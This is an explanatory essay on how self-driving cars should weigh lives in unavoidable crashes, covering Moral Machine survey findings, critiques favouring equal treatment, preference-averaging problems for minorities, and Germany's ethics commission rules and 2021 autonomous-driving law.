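Disagreement about a moral question doesn't show that it has no correct answer. People once disagreed about what causes cholera, even though there was a correct answer. Nor can we infer from widespread agreement that a moral judgment is correct. People in 42 countries ranked three trolley cases in the same order, but this may only show that people everywhere dislike pushing someone off a bridge.

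A relativist, who thinks moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture's standards, can give a better argument by asking what explains the disagreement. Evidence eventually settled the dispute about cholera, and we can say where the losing side went wrong. But no experiment could show that a child's life should count 1.4 times as much as an adult's rather than 1.2 times. People's weightings also seem to follow their way of life. For instance, the preference for sparing the young is weaker in collectivistic countries. If upbringing fully explains people's weightings, we need not suppose that anyone has detected the correct one.

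This is a serious argument, but it is weaker when circumstances explain the difference. In a country where the signals often fail and everybody ignores them, crossing on red may really be less wrong. A single principle could then be correct everywhere and still give different verdicts in different places. People can also check their moral views to some extent, since they sometimes give up a weighting when they see what it implies in another case.

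Relativism would not justify following the local majority. "Every car should respect the weightings of the country it is in" is a moral rule for all cultures, so a relativist can't claim that it is true for all of them. People within a country also disagree, so a country doesn't have just one set of standards.

A more modest position is that some weightings are wrong but several are reasonable. Someone might insist that a car must take into account how many people it kills, but accept a weight of either 1.2 or 1.4 for a child. The public could then choose among the reasonable weightings, as voters can choose among reasonable speed limits, but its support would not make an unreasonable weighting right.

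### The case for following the public

The practical reason for machines to follow the public's weightings is that self-driving cars need public acceptance. People share the road with these cars whether or not they buy one, and a crash that outrages them could lead to a ban. Suppose the cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and a disputed rule would affect who dies in ten crashes a year, with one death in each. If anger about the rule delayed the cars by a year, the delay would lead to 10,000 deaths, a thousand times as many as the rule affects in a year. People who bear a risk also have some claim to a say in it, and if nobody asks them, the programmers will decide alone.

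The Moral Machine's creators want policymakers to know the public's preferences, not necessarily to follow them. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, two psychologists who criticised the experiment, Awad and colleagues write that policymakers would benefit from knowing citizens' preferences and that it is important to anticipate how the public will feel about a car's decisions. An official who knows that most people want to spare children can still refuse to have cars programmed to do so, and can explain why before the first crash.

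*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) shows why it would be dangerous for machines to simply follow the public's weightings. If a culture assigned less value to members of an ethnic minority, self-driving cars that followed its preferences would have the same bias. Combining many people's preferences may not help, because the result is still a fact about what people want, and such facts do not establish what anyone ought to do. People may also choose on grounds other than their estimate of utility (roughly, overall well-being), which would weaken the argument that following their preferences is right because it maximises utility.

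Who has to accept the car also matters. In the studies reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, even when they imagined riding in it with their own child. But people who consider such a car moral may still be unwilling to buy it, and a manufacturer has more reason to please its customers than to please pedestrians.

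### When people can choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or gender, because they had to choose who died. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected this was why the experiment found preferences for unequal treatment. In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how to program self-driving cars, one factor at a time. About half had to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

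When people had to choose whom to save, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to all of the eight questions except whether to save more people or fewer.

The 87.7% figure also shows how badly a forced answer can measure a weight, because even a slight preference decides the answer when nothing else separates the two options. On the Moral Machine, where other features of the scene varied too, people spared women only about 55% of the time.

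People might have liked the equality option because it did not mention killing. In a second study, 843 Americans could instead answer that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most still chose this answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Most (89.9%) chose the car that ignored personal features.

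Awad and colleagues replied that one could just as well describe equal treatment as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even the milder change of wording in the second study reduced support for equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. They also reported unpublished data from their website, where visitors who had finished the 13 dilemmas could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter. The midpoint meant treating both groups equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained. For gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course versus swerving, the most common choice was the midpoint. The slider and dilemma results clearly conflicted only on social status, where people had favoured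 higher-status characters in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment when they set the slider.

The sliders are not a neutral test either, because each started at the program's estimate of the visitor's preference, and people who adjust a starting figure often adjust it too little. But the two teams disagree less than it seems. Both found that people want cars to ignore status, and that most people have little or no wish for cars to consider gender or fitness. They disagree mainly about age. Someone may want cars to ignore age as a general policy and still save the child when forced to choose, like the respondents in Flanigan and Si's examples whose priorities concern the whole rule. Telling a car to treat people equally is also an incomplete instruction, because a car that ignores age still has to take one of the two paths.

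### Judging the machine or its designers

Bigman and Gray asked how people should program cars, which may differ from asking what a car should do. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this difference with 1,002 American adults in August 2025. In their story, a mine train without brakes will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Diverting it onto a side rail would save them but kill another miner. Each participant read one of four versions, then said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

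| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human repairman who could divert the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot in the same position | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but support for diverting the train fell when the story mentioned the engineers. Compared with the robot whose programming wasn't mentioned, the share who said the train should be diverted was 10.4 percentage points lower for the programmed robot (p = 0.008) and 13.4 points lower for the engineers (p = 0.001). The 7.8-point gap between the engineers and the repairman is less certain (p = 0.058). Chen and Xie call the shift substantial, but most people favoured diverting the train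 in every version.

They suggest that people may dislike turning a desperate choice into a standing policy, or may object to leaving such a choice to a machine at all. The percentages can't be used to tell these explanations apart. The difference matters to a carmaker because a better policy would satisfy people only if the policy was what they disliked.

"What people want" could therefore mean what they want from a human driver, from a car or from the people who program it. What they want from programmers seems the best guide for programmers, who have time to reflect and whose choice will apply to many crashes. People who judge with programmers in mind are also better informed, because somebody programs every robot. But even one person may not have a single answer. In the experiment, 89 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible and that it should happen anyway.

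### What averaging does to minorities

Even if everyone answered the same question honestly, a car would need one set of weights for all of them. Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed averaging each person's weights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how averaging affects a minority, using a simplified population of two groups in which everyone in a group has the same weights.

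Suppose 70% of people care only about how many are saved, and 30% care only about who crossed legally. If each person gives their own factor a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, the average weights are 0.7 for numbers and 0.3 for legality. When the groups disagree about a crash, a machine using these averages sides with the minority only if the options differ more than 2.3 times as much in legality as in numbers, measured on comparable scales. If differences in every direction are equally likely, this happens in about 26% of disputes, slightly less than the minority's 30% share.

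The minority does worse as the groups move further apart. If we again draw each set of weights as an arrow, the minority's share of the disputes is

angle between the average and the majority's arrow / angle between the two groups' arrows

In the example, these angles are about 23° and 90°. If the groups were 150° apart, the first angle would be about 19°, and the minority would win only 13% of disputes.

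People could also lie about their weights. In the example, the majority could claim a weight of 0.90 for numbers and −0.43 for legality, as if it preferred to spare people who broke the law. Since 0.7 × −0.43 is about −0.30, this cancels the minority's 0.3, and the car ignores legality. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always get the result it wants by misreporting, whatever the minority reports. If both groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No such point exists when the groups are nearly opposed and close in size.

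Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, since their answers would not determine how any car behaved, and they clicked on pictures instead of stating weights. If a government announced that it would use the answers, people would have a reason to lie.

Other ways of combining weights also have problems. If the car uses the median of each weight, the majority in this model always wins, even when everyone is honest. If it follows the weights of one person drawn at random, the minority has a 30% chance of getting its way, equal to its share of the population, and nobody gains by lying. But this ignores everyone else's views, and few people would want a lottery to settle how cars treat human lives.

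It is also not obvious that minorities should win disputes in proportion to their numbers. If a tenth of the population wanted cars to spare the rich, that would not entitle them to win a tenth of the disputes. A more serious worry is that minorities could be the victims of the majority's preferences. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want to share the road with racist cars. No voting rule reliably protects a group whose lives most voters undervalue, but a ban on considering race would protect it however people voted.

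### Germany's answer

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) banned factors instead of weighing them. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a bishop, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. Four of its rules correspond to factors in the surveys.

| The commission's rule | What surveys found |
| --- | --- |
| Accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. | The Moral Machine found a strong preference for humans over pets. |
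| Make no distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. | The Moral Machine found a strong preference for the young and weaker ones for women and fit people. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. |
| Do not offset victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. | The Moral Machine found a strong preference for saving more people. Equal treatment was not the most common answer in Bigman and Gray's main study. |
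| Those involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who are not. | The Moral Machine found a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people crossing legally. |

The commission defended general programming to reduce injuries by comparing it with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but before anyone knows who they are, vaccination is in everyone's interest. Programming a car to minimise injuries is similar, provided it reduces every road user's risk equally.

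This condition is hard to meet. Suppose that everyone now faces a 5 in a million risk of dying on the road each year. Cars that always save the larger group might reduce this risk to 2 in a million for people who usually travel together but raise it to 7 in a million for a cyclist who rides alone. Total deaths could fall, but the cyclist would have no reason to agree to the use of such cars.

The commission still refused to let a car kill one person to save several. Its members could not reach a consensus on cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can only limit the deaths, and they recommended further study.

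They also held that nobody can impose a duty on passengers to die for others, even if the others can't be saved any other way. This conflicts with the preference of participants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* for cars that sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians. It can also conflict with the rule that protects people who had no part in creating the risk. If a car can avoid hitting a bystander only by driving off a cliff with its passenger, the principle about passengers counts against driving off the cliff, and the rule about bystanders counts against staying on the road.

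On genuine dilemmas, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving came close to the view that no formula can replace judgement. A driver who kills someone to save others acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable, and a court can consider the special circumstances afterwards. The commission thought that nobody could readily program such judgements in advance. This may be right, but programmers still need to know what the car will do in a dilemma.

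In 2021, Germany turned part of this into law. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the act on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give the highest priority to human life. If harm to people is unavoidable, the system must not give some people more weight than others because of age, sex, physical or mental condition, or any other personal characteristic. The provision does not mention the number of people at risk, offsetting victims against one another, or people who had no part in creating the risk. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, therefore refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

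The act also allows the transport ministry to set more detailed technical requirements, and the ministry's 2022 ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, governs the approval and operation of such vehicles. Lawmakers last amended the ordinance in May 2026. A research note from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, calls the country a pioneer in this area of law. Other countries that copy the act's provision on accidents would also have to decide for themselves whether the number of people at risk should matter.

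### A car that crosses a border

Suppose two neighbouring countries each program cars with their own public's weightings. An adult counts as 1 in both, but a child counts as 1.6 in country A and 1.4 in country B. A car from A crosses into B, where it must hit either two children or three adults. By A's weightings, the children count for 3.2 and the adults for 3, so the car would hit the adults. By B's weightings, the children count for 2.8, so it would hit the children.

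The best argument for using B's weightings is that traffic law already works this way. A car obeys the speed limit of the country it is in, and people in B had some say in B's rules and none in A's. But a speed limit mainly coordinates what drivers do, while these weightings rank the people a car might kill. It is hard to believe that a child's claim to protection changes at the border. Victims also don't always share the local weightings, since the children might be tourists from A.

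A single worldwide standard would avoid this, but someone would have to choose it. If it were an average of everyone's weightings, people in small countries with unusual views would be in the same position as the minority Feffer and colleagues describe. Feffer and colleagues mention a survey by Carlo Pugnetti and Remo Schläpfer in which Swiss residents' preferences differed from those of people in other countries. Local weightings would give the Swiss majority more influence, but minorities within Switzerland would still have the same problem.

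The choice may matter less than it seems, because most countries favour the same groups and differ mainly in how strongly. A reasonable compromise would ban distinctions by personal features everywhere and let each country decide how much other factors count. For example, how much less weight a car should give to pedestrians who crossed on red could depend on whether the local signals work and whether people can be expected to obey them.

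### Whether accident dilemmas should guide design

One could object that this effort goes into crashes that hardly ever happen. The German commission gave priority to preventing dilemmas, for example by limiting cars to roads they can handle and giving them better sensors and brakes. It also noted that cars did not yet have the information to compare harms as reliably as textbook dilemmas assume.

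The rarity of true dilemmas is a weak objection on its own. If a car met one only once in ten billion kilometres, a fleet that drove a trillion kilometres a year would still meet 100 a year. Better brakes save lives in far more crashes, so there is good reason to work on brakes first, but that doesn't settle what the software should do in those 100 dilemmas.

A stronger objection is that the Moral Machine's dilemmas treat each death as certain. Suppose a child counts as 1.4 and an adult as 1. If each path would certainly kill one of them, the car spares the child. But a real car might identify the smaller figure as a child with only 70% confidence, which lowers that person's expected weight to 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.28. It might also estimate a 60% chance of killing that person on one path and a 90% chance of killing the adult on the other. The expected losses are then 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.77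 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the car steers towards the probable child, because the difference in the chance of death outweighs the difference in how much each person counts.

The best reply is that ordinary driving already distributes risk. A car that moves away from a truck may move closer to a cyclist, as in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, and such trade-offs arise on every trip. Under the commission's own rules, cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which gives them priority long before a crash becomes unavoidable.

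This reply shows that cars need weightings, but not that they need the weightings people reveal in forced dilemmas. Someone who would save three people rather than one may not want a cyclist to face slightly more danger every day so that three drivers arrive sooner. Researchers who want the public's help with weightings for ordinary driving should ask about that kind of choice, such as how long a driver should wait behind a cyclist before passing with less room.
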